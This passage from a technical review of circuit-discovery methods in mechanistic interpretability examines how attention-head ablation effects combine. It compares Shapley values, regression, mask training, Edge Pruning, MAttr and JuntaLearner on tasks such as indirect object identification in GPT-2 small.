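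| Heads ablated | Character | Sum of single effects | Joint effect | Joint effect ÷ sum (before rounding) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L22H9 and L22H3 | Warm | 0.018 | 0.032 | 1.74 |
| L22H10 and L22H11 | Warm | 0.019 | 0.004 | 0.24 |
| L22H3 and L18H5 | Warm | 0.015 | 0.002 | 0.16 |
| Top six | Warm | 0.032 | 0.006 | 0.18 |
| Top six | Approval-seeking | 0.014 | 0.002 | 0.17 |
| Top six | Conflict-avoiding | 0.017 | 0.004 | 0.24 |
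| Top ten | Warm | 0.072 | 0.070 | 0.96 |
| Top ten | Approval-seeking | 0.035 | 0.052 | 1.48 |
| Top ten | Conflict-avoiding | 0.048 | 0.061 | 1.27 |

For the top six heads, the sum of their single effects is four to six times too high. For the top ten, it ranges from about right to a third too low. The ratio of 0.96 for the warm character probably comes from errors that cancel rather than from heads acting independently, because pairs of heads for that character have ratios from 0.16 to 1.74.

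These ratios don't necessarily show interactions between the heads, because KL divergence isn't additive even when the changes in the logits are. For small changes, it is about half the probability-weighted variance of the logit changes, the same quantity $V(d)$ that Gong and colleagues use in their backup-head method. If ablating heads A and B changes the logits by $d_A$ and $d_B$, and these changes add exactly, then:

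$$\mathrm{KL}_{AB}\approx\tfrac12V(d_A+d_B)\approx\mathrm{KL}_A+\mathrm{KL}_B+\mathrm{Cov}(d_A,d_B)$$

Suppose two tokens are equally likely and ablating either of two heads shifts their logit difference by 0.2. Each ablation alone gives a KL divergence of about 0.005. If both shifts favour the same token, ablating both heads gives 0.020, twice the sum of the single effects. If the shifts favour different tokens, they cancel and the joint KL divergence is zero. So even when two heads' effects on the logits add exactly, the ratio of the joint KL divergence to the sum can be anywhere from 0 to 2. All six pairs that Jain and colleagues tested fall in that range. For ten heads, the ratio could be as high as 10.

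Jain and colleagues call the pairs with low ratios redundant and describe the heads as backups for each other. This seems backwards, because heads that could replace each other would have a high ratio. Removing L22H11 alone gives a KL divergence of 0.011 for the warm character, according to a separate list of single-head results, but removing it together with L22H10 gives only 0.004. Two heads that push the output in opposite directions would explain this better.

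The numbers themselves are also rough. In the separate list, the single effects of L22H9 and L22H3 add up to 0.015, not 0.018.

### Induction heads and the heads around them

Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, grouped heads without measuring any effects on the output. (This is a different Wang from the lead researcher of the IOI study.) For each pair of components, Wang calculated how well the directions that the earlier one writes to match the directions that the later one reads from:

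$$C=\frac{\|RW\|_F}{\|R\|_F\,\|W\|_F}$$

Here $W$ is the earlier component's write matrix, $R$ is the later one's read matrix, and $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. A clustering algorithm then divided the heads of GPT-2 small into five communities. One of these, with 30 heads, contained all five heads that Wang had identified as induction heads from their behaviour.

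To test this community, Wang gave the model 128 random tokens followed by the same 128 tokens again. A model that can copy from earlier in the text predicts the second half much better than the first, and Wang calls this improvement the induction gain. The table shows how much of the gain mean ablation removes.

| Heads ablated | Induction gain lost |
|---|---|
| Five induction heads | 60.8% |
| Whole community of 30 | 94.7% |
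| 30 random heads, with the same number in each layer | 1.9% |

The result for the whole community held up in six models, the largest with 2.8 billion parameters.

Once the five induction heads are gone, removing the other 25 eliminates another 34% of the original gain. Wang describes these 25 heads as nearly inert individually and concludes that they contain redundant machinery. If that is right, adding up single effects would miss most of this loss. But 25 small effects can add up, and heads can also matter as a group because they supply the induction heads with information. Removing the 25 heads while keeping the five induction heads would help distinguish these explanations, because the model should keep most of its gain if the 25 are backups for the induction heads.

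### A ranking whose later heads do more

Khan, P and Shaik (2026), in *Deneb-Vritra*, studied Laya, a 421-million-parameter model that chooses between options, each with a name and a description. They moved the names onto the wrong descriptions and measured how often the model chose the option with the right name but the wrong description. They ranked all 448 heads by how much mean-ablating each one reduced that option's lead. Then they removed the top-ranked heads together and tested the model on new types of question.

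| Heads ablated | Chose by name | Accuracy with names in the right place |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 90.3% |
| Top 1 | 70.6% | 90.3% |
| Top 10 | 66.9% | 87.5% |
| Top 20 | 65.0% | 87.2% |
| Top 40 | 40.6% | 74.7% |

Removing the first 20 heads lowers the rate by 10 points, and removing the next 20, which ranked lower, lowers it by another 24. If the effects were additive on this measure, removing the second 20 would lower the rate by no more than removing the first 20 did.

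The measure probably explains much of this. A choice changes only when another option overtakes the named one, and the named option led the correct one by a median of 12.2 logits. Removing the first heads can reduce this lead considerably without changing many choices. Ordinary accuracy falls too, so some of the later drop is general damage.

Khan and colleagues also blocked the model from reading each option's name when scoring that option. Blocking this in layers 14 to 17 lowered the rate by 50.7 points. Blocking it in layer 16 alone had about four-fifths of that effect (41.2 points), so most of the effect seems to come from layer 16, with a smaller contribution from the neighbouring layers. They conclude that several layers read the name redundantly, but if other layers could fully replace layer 16, blocking it alone would have had little effect.

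### Where addition works

Adding single effects predicted the combined effect well for the attention heads in the gender bias study by Vig and colleagues. It also works well for some heads in the IOI circuit, such as L7H3, an S-inhibition head, and L2H2, a previous token head, whose interaction is only −0.004, less than 1% of their combined effect. The same is true of the three backup heads that barely interact with the name movers as a group (L10H10, L10H1 and L9H0) and of Gong and colleagues' random sets of eleven heads.

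The similarity of the prompts is one likely reason, since Vig and colleagues changed only a pronoun, but the evidence for this is mostly indirect. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared similar and dissimilar prompts, but they tested whether noising and denoising ranked individual heads in the same order, not whether single effects add up. Repeating the 26-head knockout with the two names swapped would be a more direct test. Even then, good agreement could arise partly because swapping the names hides the induction heads, which leaves fewer effects to interact.

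The effects of random heads may be roughly additive because most of these heads have little to do with each other on a given task, but a researcher can't easily tell in advance which heads are unrelated. The backup head L11H2 has an interaction of only +0.008 with the name mover L9H9, which would normally suggest that the two are independent. Its interaction with all three name movers together is +0.596. Either L11H2 interacts with one of the other two name movers, or the interaction appears only when several of them are removed. Testing L11H2 against L9H9 alone would miss the interaction in either case.

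The weights might help identify related heads, since Wang's coupling coefficient takes only seconds to calculate for all of GPT-2 small. For example, the previous token head L4H11 has the strongest coupling into the keys of every induction head, which fits its known role. But a strong coupling shows that two heads could communicate, and they may not do so on a particular task. Heads can also interact without communicating, for instance when a later component reads both their outputs.

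When effects are small, the prediction error is smaller in absolute terms, but not necessarily relative to the effects. Patching L8H6 removes between 28% and 82% of the effect of each of its nine suppliers. Among the weaker ones, L5H8's effect falls from 0.106 to 0.019, and L2H2's from 0.059 to 0.028. Errors of this size hardly matter when predicting the combined effect of a pair that includes L8H6, because L8H6's own effect is 1.21.

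Small pairwise interactions add up in a larger group. The 36 interactions between S-inhibition heads and their suppliers average only −0.10, but they total −3.49, nearly as much as the model's full preference for the right name. The number of pairs also grows much faster than the number of heads, from 45 pairs among ten heads to 325 among 26. Even if every pair is nearly additive, the prediction for the group can be far off, especially if most of the small errors have the same sign.

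## Does averaging a component's effect over many combinations give a better ranking?

A single-patch score measures a component's effect in one setting, with everything else clean (noising) or corrupted (denoising). A researcher can instead measure the effect with many different sets of other components removed and average the results. These averages can predict joint effects better than single-patch scores do, but each average still combines several kinds of interaction into one number.

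### The Shapley value

The best-known average of this kind is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 as a fair way to divide a group's reward among its members. For a model, the researcher removes all the components one at a time in some order and records how much each removal lowers the output. A component's Shapley value is its average over all possible orders. With $n$ components, and $S_\pi^i$ for the set removed before component $i$ in order $\pi$:

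$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\Big[E(S_\pi^i\cup\{i\})-E(S_\pi^i)\Big]$$

In the example of the two heads joined by AND, OR or addition, the behaviour accounts for 2 points of logit difference. The noising calculation is short because the heads can be noised in only two orders.

| Arrangement | Effect of A, removed first | Effect of A, removed second | Shapley value of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 2 | 0 | 1 |
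| OR | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Addition | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each head gets a score of 1, half of the 2 points, in every arrangement. That is an improvement for the OR heads, whose single noising effects are zero. But a researcher can't tell from these scores whether removing one head would destroy the behaviour, halve it or leave it intact.

The Shapley value also avoids the choice between noising and denoising. Reversing an order of removal gives an order of restoration with the same changes in output, so both directions have the same average. If we treat a head and everything that bypasses it as the only two components, the head's Shapley value is the average of its noising and denoising effects. For Vaidyanathan and colleagues' measurements on indirect object identification (IOI), this average is 1.43 for the name mover L9H9, 0.60 for the S-inhibition head L8H6, 0.55 for the induction head L5H5 and 0.31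 for the name mover L9H6. All four count as helpful, whereas noising alone made L9H6 look harmful and denoising alone made L8H6 look useless. Adding the two effects, as Chen and colleagues do for edges, produces the same ranking as averaging them.

### How redundancy changes the ranking

In terms of the expansion over subsets, the Shapley value divides each interaction equally among the components involved:

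$$\phi_i=\sum_{T\ni i}\frac{I(T)}{|T|}$$

The Shapley values therefore add up to the joint effect of removing everything, but the values for a smaller group may not add up to the effect of removing that group. In the OR arrangement, the two values add up to the correct total of 2, but neither equals the effect of removing just one head.

Dividing credit among redundant components can improve a top-k selection. In the earlier example with three heads, top-k selected A and B, which carry the same information and together restored only 3.0. The Shapley values are 1.55 for A, 1.45 for B and 2.0 for C. Ranking by these values selects C and A, which together restore 5.0.

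That success depends on the numbers. If A and B each restored 5.0 alone and still 5.0 together, their Shapley values would be 2.5 each, and top-k would again choose both over C. Averaging can also rank interchangeable components too low. If ten heads can all replace one another and together account for 3 points, each gets 0.3. An independent head worth 0.5 would rank above all ten, although removing the whole group would lose six times as many points as removing that head.

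### Neuron Shapley and its cost

Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, applied this idea to image classifiers. Their components were convolutional filters, each of which responds to a visual pattern, and they removed a filter by fixing its output at its average. They justify the Shapley value with three requirements:

- A component that never changes the output gets zero.
- Two components that are interchangeable in every setting get the same score.
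- If the performance measure is the sum of two measures, each component's score is the sum of its scores on the two.

The Shapley value is the only division of the full performance that satisfies all three fairness requirements. But meeting them doesn't guarantee that the highest-scoring components form the best circuit.

Ghorbani and Zou's largest model, Inception-v3, had 17,216 filters, too many for an exact calculation. They instead sampled random orders, removed filters in each order until accuracy collapsed, and assigned the remaining filters in that order a contribution of zero. They also concentrated the sampling on filters whose place in the top 100 was still uncertain. On a smaller model, concentrating the sampling this way cut the number of samples to about 9% of what ordinary sampling needed.

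The calculation for Inception-v3 still took 21 hours on 100 machines. Ghorbani and Zou report about 45 million forward passes, although they describe 3,000 orders with at most 1,500 removals each, which would take about a tenth of that. GPT-2 small has only 144 heads, so 1,000 random orders would take 144,000 runs per prompt pair.

Removing the ten filters with the highest scores lowered accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters had no effect. In a separate test on four image classes, removing the filters with the highest Shapley values for a class damaged recognition of that class more than removing the filters with the largest effects when removed alone. These results support averaging as a way to find groups of filters whose removal is damaging, but they don't test whether the scores predict the amount of damage.

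### Fitting scores to random ablations

Regression offers a more direct way to get scores that predict joint effects. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, use the following procedure for each input:

1. Choose a random set containing a fixed share of the components, such as 5%.
2. Ablate the whole set and record the output. Their measure is usually the logit of the right answer minus the highest logit of any wrong answer.
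3. Repeat this many thousands of times with new random sets.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the output from which components are intact.
5. Use each component's coefficient as its score.

To test the scores, they ablate new random sets and compare the actual outputs with the linear model's predictions. For an ImageNet classifier with 22,720 filters, the average correlation was 0.65 when they ablated 5% of the filters, compared with 0.34 for predictions from the sum of single effects. Squaring these correlations shows that a straight-line fit to the predictions could account for about 42% and 12% of the variation, respectively.

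Regression doesn't necessarily take more runs than single ablation. On ImageNet, it still outperformed single ablation when the number of random ablations was cut from 100,000 to 20,000, which is fewer than the 22,720 runs needed to ablate every filter once. Each run removes 5% of the filters, so each filter is removed in about 1,000 runs.

Shah and colleagues also tested two language models. They scored individual weight vectors in GPT-2 and blocks of ten in Phi-2, so the components were much smaller than attention heads.

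| Model and task | Components | Correlation, 1% ablated | Correlation, 2.5% ablated | Correlation, 5% ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, predicting short stories | 64,512 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Phi-2, yes-or-no questions about a passage | 55,552 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.58 |

These correlations show that a linear model can predict much of the effect of a random ablation in a language model, despite the interactions. They don't show an advantage over single ablation, because the language model tests didn't compare the two. Correlation is also unaffected by scale. If every predicted fall were twice the real one, the correlation would still be perfect, but a researcher adding up the scores would overestimate the total fall by a factor of two.

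Random sets are also an easier test than circuits because a random 5% of the components will contain few groups that work closely together, whereas a circuit consists largely of such groups. Shah and colleagues did use their scores to choose a small set. Ablating the eight filters they chose cut an ImageNet model's accuracy on pictures of chain-link fences from 66% to 20% while preserving its overall accuracy. Comparing this result with the effect of ablating eight filters chosen by their single effects would show how much of the success comes from averaging.

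### Adding interaction terms to the regression

A linear model has no term for interactions, so it can't separate AND from OR. ProxySPEX, the method by Butler and colleagues, adds such terms but keeps only the largest. It tests random combinations of kept and removed parts, then fits gradient-boosted trees, a series of small decision trees that each correct the errors of the previous ones. A tree that first asks whether A is present and then whether B is present can represent an interaction between them. The method converts the trees into a sum with one coefficient per group of parts. For a group $T$, with $f(S)$ for the output when only the parts in $S$ are kept:

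$$F(T)=\frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{S}(-1)^{|S\cap T|}f(S)$$

The two-head example shows what the extra terms contribute:

| Arrangement | Coefficient for A | Coefficient for B | Coefficient for A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| OR | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Addition | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

The coefficients for the separate heads are identical, as the Shapley values were, but the pair's coefficient distinguishes the three arrangements. (The minus signs for A and B come from the formula's convention and don't mean that the heads are harmful.)

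When Butler and colleagues explained outputs in terms of parts of the input, about 200 coefficients were enough to represent the fitted trees. The method predicted outputs roughly 15% to 25% better than the lasso, a linear regression that sets many small coefficients to zero. Its accuracy kept improving with more samples after the lasso's had levelled off, as expected if the remaining errors came from interactions. On attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they could also remove more heads with this method than with the lasso.

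*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that interaction terms are unnecessary for finding the heads a model needs for a particular task. It compares ProxySPEX with a linear method on school mathematics problems in Llama 3.1 8B, using each method to select five heads and measuring accuracy after ablating them. The linear method did about as well with 300 evaluations as ProxySPEX did with 500.

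The comparison is a weak test of interactions. ProxySPEX had a tenth of the 5,000 evaluations its developers used for each set of three layers, and it searched only layers 14 to 16, while the linear method searched all 1,024 heads. The five heads also have large separate effects, which makes them the easiest kind to find without interaction terms. The result suggests that a linear model is good enough to locate a few very important heads with little compute, which is a narrower task than predicting how a larger group will behave.

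### Every combination of ten IOI heads

If the set of heads is small enough, a researcher can run every combination instead of sampling. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* does this for ten IOI heads in GPT-2 small: three name movers, four S-inhibition heads, and one head each from the induction, duplicate token and previous token groups. Each of the ten is either intact or mean-ablated, which gives 1,024 combinations, and the other 134 heads are never ablated. Running them all on five samples of 30 prompts took about 21 minutes on a single CPU.

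For each head, the analysis measures the gain in logit difference from restoring it in each of the 512 settings of the other nine heads. It uses the smallest and largest gains instead of an average. Redundancy is the gain when all nine other heads are ablated minus the smallest gain in any setting. Synergy is the largest gain minus the gain when all nine are ablated.

| Head | Gain with the other nine ablated | Smallest gain | Largest gain |
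|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 (name mover) | −0.05 | −0.27 | 0.53 |
| L9H6 (name mover) | 0.15 | −1.21 | 0.19 |
| L10H0 (name mover) | −0.24 | −0.25 | 0.78 |
| L8H6 (S-inhibition) | 0.47 | 0.32 | 1.82 |
| L5H5 (induction) | 0.37 | 0.22 | 1.51 |
| L4H11 (previous token) | −0.02 | −0.04 | 0.44 |

The paper finds that L9H9, L10H0 and L4H11 contribute in pairs but hardly at all alone. This finding depends on an unusual definition of the single effect. The first column gives the effect of restoring one head while the other nine are ablated, which is closer to denoising than to an ordinary single ablation. Even on this measure, L10H0's effect (−0.24) is about as large in magnitude as that of the S-inhibition head L7H3 (+0.22).

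The choice of the ten heads probably explains much of the pattern. When the other nine are ablated, L9H9 loses all four S-inhibition heads that direct its attention away from "John", and L4H11 loses the strongest of the induction heads that use its output. Losing those induction heads seems to explain L4H11's low score better than mean ablation does, since L4H11 ranks seventh under exact patching.

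The pair analysis measures how much the gain from restoring two heads together differs from the sum of their separate gains. Synergy is the largest positive difference across all settings of the other eight heads, and redundancy is the largest negative difference.

| Pair | Average synergy | Average redundancy |
|---|---|---|
| Induction and S-inhibition | 0.383 | 0.003 |
| Induction and previous token | 0.282 | 0.000 |
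| Two name movers | 0.272 | 0.165 |
| Two S-inhibition heads | 0.200 | 0.039 |
| Duplicate token and induction | 0.000 | 0.226 |

Most of this fits the heads' known roles, with synergy where one head feeds another and redundancy between the two that detect the repeated name. The paper describes pairs with the same role as mainly redundant, but its own averages show more synergy than redundancy for both kinds of same-role pair.

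Synergy and redundancy values are extremes rather than averages, so one unusual setting out of 256 is enough to give a pair a high value. The value also doesn't show how often the interaction occurs. A researcher still needs the result for a particular combination to know what that knockout will do.

The paper checks its choice of heads by leaving out one at a time and by swapping in others with the same roles. The ranking of roles hardly changed, with rank correlations above 0.9. But these checks are less informative about individual heads, and swapping heads within a role doesn't bring in the backup or negative name movers. Those heads stay active in all 1,024 runs, so they can compensate for a missing name mover or suppress a restored one. That may be why restoring L9H6 can lower the logit difference by as much as 1.21. Running all 67 million combinations of the full 26-head circuit would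 take about two and a half years at the same speed.

### How many components to remove

Suppose a researcher ablates every other component independently with probability $p$. The average effect of component $i$ is then:

$$w_i(p)=\sum_{T\ni i}p^{|T|-1}\,I(T)$$

An interaction contributes only when all the other members of its group are ablated, so the terms for larger groups have higher powers of $p$. The formula gives the ordinary single effect at $p=0$ and the effect with everything else already ablated at $p=1$. Averaging over all values of $p$ from 0 to 1 gives the Shapley value.

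| Arrangement | Single effect | 5% ablated | 50% ablated | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two heads joined by AND, worth 2 points | 2 | 1.9 | 1 | 1 |
| Two heads joined by OR, worth 2 points | 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| Three replaceable heads, worth 3 points | 0 | 0.0075 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Ten replaceable heads, worth 3 points | 0 | almost 0 | 0.006 | 0.3 |

When 5% of components are ablated at random, two heads that can replace each other each get only a twentieth of the score they would have without a substitute. Light random ablation therefore does little to solve the problem of backups, even if it predicts the effects of other light ablations well.

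Ablating more components at once gives redundant components more credit but can stop the model from working. Inception-v3 fails after losing about 10% of its filters at random, so Ghorbani and Zou assign an effect of zero to every later removal in each random order. Their Shapley values are formally averages over sets of every size, but in practice they reflect the first tenth of the removals, so they probably give little credit to filters with a backup.

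Ablation can put a model into states that never occur in normal use, even before the model fails. Shah and colleagues point out that setting a component to zero doesn't remove it from the computation, and later components receive activations unlike those they were trained on. In a language model, normalisation also rescales whatever remains. An effect measured in such a state may have little to do with what the component does in the intact model.

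Shah and colleagues chose ablation rates of 5% or 10% for their image models because larger ablations severely damaged some of them. They also tried halving activations instead of setting them to zero. On a small image classifier, the resulting scores kept a correlation above 0.75 for most ablation rates from 1% to 40%, and they also predicted the effects of zero ablation. A smaller change to each component can therefore cover more components at once, although a backup component with halved activations may still perform much of its function.

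How much to ablate when fitting the scores depends on the prediction the researcher needs. On ImageNet, scores fitted with 5% of components ablated worked better for small ablations, and scores fitted with 10% ablated worked better for larger ones. Testing the faithfulness of the 26-head IOI circuit means ablating the other 118 heads, or 82% of the total, so scores fitted at 5% come from a very different setting.

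Fitting the scores with 82% of components patched wouldn't be enough either, because patching that many at random would nearly always break the circuit. If a head needs three particular partners, all three are intact in only about 0.6% of runs, and in the rest the head appears to do nothing. One alternative is to learn which sets to sample, so that more runs leave useful combinations intact.

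## Can a method search for the whole set instead of ranking components one by one?

Most randomly sampled sets either break the model or barely affect it. A search can use each result to choose better sets to try next. Because it tests components together, it can also detect interactions that single patches miss. The result depends on whether the researcher searches for components that are sufficient to produce the behaviour or components that are necessary for it.

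### A dial for every component

Most of these searches train a mask. The researcher leaves the model's weights alone and gives each component $i$ a number $z_i$ between 0 and 1. With $a_i$ for what the component computes in the current run and $a_i'$ for its saved activation from the corrupted prompt, later components receive:

$$z_i\,a_i+(1-z_i)\,a_i'$$

At 1 the component works normally, and at 0 it is patched. The output changes smoothly in between, so the researcher can adjust all the numbers together by gradient descent. A typical loss has two parts:

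$$\text{loss}=\text{behaviour lost}+\lambda\sum_i z_i$$

The first part rewards keeping the components the behaviour needs, and the second penalizes each component kept, with weight $\lambda$. At the end, the researcher rounds each number to 0 or 1.

Training a mask can account for interactions between components. In an earlier made-up example, heads D and E restore nothing separately but 6.0 together. With a mask, the restored behaviour might be $6z_Dz_E$. If both mask values start at 0.5, increasing either one raises the restored behaviour at a rate of 3, so training keeps both heads.

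Take two heads, A and B, that carry the same information, worth 3 points. The restored behaviour is $3[1-(1-z_A)(1-z_B)]$, and increasing $z_A$ raises it at a rate of $3(1-z_B)$. Suppose the penalty is 1 per unit of $z$, A is at 0.7 and B is at 0.6. The net rate is +0.2 for A and −0.1 for B, so A rises and B falls. Each step increases A's net rate and decreases B's, until only A is left. Unlike top-k selection, the mask leaves out the duplicate, but training would have kept B instead if B had started slightly ahead.

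### Edge Pruning

The best-known mask method for circuits is Edge Pruning. In *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024) gave each edge, or connection between components, its own mask and trained the masks so that the masked model's output probabilities would match the full model's. They gradually raised the share of edges that training had to remove. Training struggled to reach small circuits with edge masks alone, so they also gave each component a mask that switches off all its outgoing edges at once.

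They compared the result with ACDC and edge attribution patching (EAP) on indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small, using 30 sentence templates. Each method removed about 96.6% of the edges. The table shows the KL divergence between each circuit's output probabilities and the full model's (lower is better).

| Method | KL, 200 examples | Time | KL, 100,000 examples | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
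| ACDC | 0.92 | 5.2 hours | Not run | – |
| EAP | 3.47 | 21 seconds | 3.78 | 3.4 hours |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 46 minutes | 0.20 | 51 minutes |

Bhaskar and colleagues calculate that choosing at random between the two names would give 0.69, so ACDC's circuit does worse than chance. Edge Pruning has an advantage because it trains on the measure used in the test, though the test prompts were new. On a simpler version of IOI with one template, the methods' scores were much closer. Bhaskar and colleagues suspect that testing edges one at a time is good enough for a task that simple.

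The method also works on larger models, but it needs a lot of compute. In CodeLlama-13B, which has 3.9 million edges, it found a circuit of 1,041 edges that evaluates logical expressions with 79% accuracy, compared with 82% for the full model. That run took about 35 hours on 32 GPUs.

### One ranking for every size

An older mask gives a circuit of one size. To compare sizes, the researcher has to train again with a different penalty for keeping components, and it is hard to guess which penalty will produce a given size. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) removes the penalty. Its method, MAttr, learns one score per component, and each training step works as follows.

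1. Pick a random budget $k$ between 1 and the number of components minus 1.
2. Convert the scores into dials that add up to exactly $k$.
3. Run the model with those dials on a pair of prompts.
4. Adjust the scores to increase the logit difference.

For step 2, they add the same constant $c_k$ to every score $s_i$ and apply the sigmoid function $\sigma$, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1:

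$$z_i=\sigma(s_i+c_k),\qquad \sum_i z_i=k$$

Three components with scores of 2, 0 and −2 get dials of 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04 when the budget is 1, and 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29 when it is 2. A larger budget raises every dial without changing their order. The circuits for different sizes therefore nest like Russian dolls, which explains the name.

The method is closely related to EAP-IG's averaged gradients. All scores start at zero, so every component has the same mask value in the first step. Arora and colleagues prove that one step of plain gradient descent gives, on average, a version of integrated gradients. Further training is needed before a component's score can respond to which other components have higher mask values.

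MAttr leads the public ranking of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), with an average circuit performance ratio (CPR) of 5.6 compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. At that ratio, its circuits produce, on average, more than five times the full model's logit difference. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that exceeding the full model's difference raises CPR and that the metric favours large circuits. On their own measure, which uses accuracy and gives small circuits more weight, MAttr beats integrated gradients for some kinds of component and is close behind for others. When small budgets are chosen more often, MAttr moves ahead of integrated gradients, but its CPR falls.

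Nesting also limits which sets a method can find. Suppose head A restores 3.0 alone, while heads D and E restore 6.0 together and nothing separately. Then A is the best single head, but D and E are the best pair, and no ranking can give both answers. This may not matter much in practice, since Arora and colleagues found that two older mask methods selected nearly nested sets even though they could select unrelated ones at each size. Sweeping those methods over many sizes took about 50 times as much compute as MAttr and still gave worse results.

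### Keeping a set and removing it

Edge Pruning and MAttr look for a set that is enough to produce the behaviour when the researcher patches everything else. A researcher who wants to switch a behaviour off needs a set whose removal destroys it. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the measure for this second goal *kill*. Let $C$ be the circuit, $R$ all the other candidate components, and $E$ the joint effect of patching a set in the clean run. Then:

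$$\text{kill}=\frac{E(C)}{E(C\cup R)},\qquad \text{faithfulness}=\frac{E(C\cup R)-E(R)}{E(C\cup R)}$$

Kill is 1 when removing the circuit does as much damage as removing every candidate. Subtracting one from the other gives:

$$\text{kill}-\text{faithfulness}=\frac{E(C)+E(R)-E(C\cup R)}{E(C\cup R)}$$

The numerator is the interaction between the circuit and the rest of the model, with its sign reversed. The two measures agree only if that interaction is zero. In the earlier experiment on GPT-2 small, the joint effects were 4.75 for the 26 IOI heads in the circuit, 1.44 for the other heads and 3.68 for all 144. These effects give the circuit a kill score of 129% but a faithfulness of 61%.

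The gap can also go the other way. If A and B carry the same information, A alone is a perfectly faithful circuit, but removing it from the full model has no effect because B is still there. Bhaskar and colleagues saw a milder form of this, where some edges that made no difference to the full model mattered inside the circuit, perhaps because their backups had been removed.

Zheng, He and colleagues (2027), in *S3martCirc*, tested several methods on IOI in GPT-2 small. Each method chose a set of attention heads and individual MLP neurons, and the researchers then removed only that set. They averaged the results over three runs.

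| Method | Components removed | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Exact single patches | 39 | 71% |
| Attribution patching | 48 | 13% |
| Pruning mask | 38 | 0% |
| S3martCirc | 76 | 96% |
| Random | 77 | 0% |

The comparison doesn't establish that the pruning mask finds a set that suffices without being necessary, although it looks like a clear case. Zheng and colleagues adapted the mask from edges to whole components, and it did no better than random selection, so the adaptation may work badly. S3martCirc also trains its mask to keep the behaviour, yet removing its set severely damages that behaviour. It additionally alternates between selecting components and sorting them by whether they transform information or mainly pass it along. Its set is twice as large as the one from exact patches, and the exact-patch result varied widely between runs.

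### Holding later components in place

Removing a set of components has little effect when later components compensate. Vaidyanathan and colleagues block the compensation with an idea from the philosophy of causation. In the example with Suzy, Billy and the bottle, we can hold fixed that Billy's rock never hits and then remove Suzy's throw. The bottle doesn't break, which shows that her throw mattered.

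The researcher patches a set of components and holds some of the later ones, which Vaidyanathan and colleagues call *witnesses*, at their clean-run values. Researchers rarely know which components to hold fixed, so they choose them at random and average the results. Unlike conditional co-ablation, this method doesn't require knowing the primary heads in advance.

| IOI heads patched as a group | Ordinary effect | Effect averaged over witnesses |
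|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 0.14 | 1.16 |
| Backup name movers | 0.74 | 0.60 |

The backups seem more important than the name movers without pinning, but less important with it. Pinning keeps the backups from compensating, which could explain the reversal, but it also holds the later negative name movers at their usual strength, so they keep lowering the logit for "Mary" after the name movers have stopped raising it. This second effect fits the earlier measurements, in which the negative head L10H7 changed more than all eight backups combined.

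Pinning can also hide heads that matter. A duplicate token head influences the answer mainly through the S-inhibition heads, so patching it has almost no effect if the researcher pins those. Pinning every later head leaves little more than the patched head's direct effect, much as path patching does when its target is the final logits.

### How JuntaLearner searches

Vaidyanathan and colleagues built a search method, JuntaLearner, that scores whole sets by how much damage patching them does. It proceeds as follows.

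1. Give every attention head a score of zero.
2. Add random noise to the scores and take the $k$ heads with the highest totals as a set. Draw several sets this way.
3. For each set, pin a chosen share of the later heads: none, half or all.
4. Patch each set with activations from the corrupted prompts and measure the fall in logit difference.
5. Use the gradient to raise the scores of heads that make the fall larger.
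6. When the top of the ranking settles or the steps for this set size run out, reduce $k$ and continue from the current scores.

On GPT-2 small, the default set sizes are 20, 10, 6, 3 and 1 heads. Large sets can reveal effects that appear only when several heads change together, and smaller sets help separate the heads that matter from those that were just in the same set. Suppose heads A and B are interchangeable. Once a set includes A, the gradient for B shows what B does without A, which a single patch in the intact model can't measure.

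JuntaLearner patches heads completely during each run, whereas MAttr runs the model on blends of clean and corrupted activations. But step 5 still relies on gradients. Choosing the top $k$ heads is a discontinuous operation with no gradient of its own, so the method replaces it with a smooth approximation when computing the update.

The final scores rank heads poorly because the optimiser adjusts its step size separately for each head, so a small, steady effect can end up with the same score as a large, occasional one. JuntaLearner therefore ranks heads by the sum of their gradients over the whole run, after rescaling each step and capping unusually large values. Vaidyanathan and colleagues describe these as engineering choices that their theory doesn't dictate.

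### Damage to other tasks

A set can get a high kill score by breaking something that every task needs. In GPT-2 small, patching the first MLP layer alone destroys performance on all the tasks that Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested. Their second measure, *net*, subtracts the average damage to other tasks:

$$\text{net}=\min(1,\text{kill})-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\max(0,\text{kill}_j)$$

Here $\text{kill}_j$ is the same circuit's kill score on another task $j$. If removing an IOI circuit gives a kill score of 0.9 on IOI and 0.3, 0.1 and −0.2 on three other tasks, the average damage is 0.13 and net is 0.77. The −0.2 counts as zero, so better performance on one task can't offset damage to another.

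This kind of check is useful because circuits for different tasks often overlap. Across five models, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* found that circuits built from whole components consist largely of the same MLP blocks, whatever the task. Circuits built from single neurons were more task-specific but varied more between examples.

### How close do exact single effects come?

Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared the methods on fifteen model-task pairs, using five tasks (IOI, subject-verb agreement, two-digit addition, copying a repeated sequence, and tracking which object is in which box) in each of GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They computed kill and net at each size up to roughly the top 25 heads and averaged over sizes on a logarithmic scale, so the first five heads count about as much as the next twenty. They averaged faithfulness the same way over a wider range of sizes,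 and capped every score at 1.

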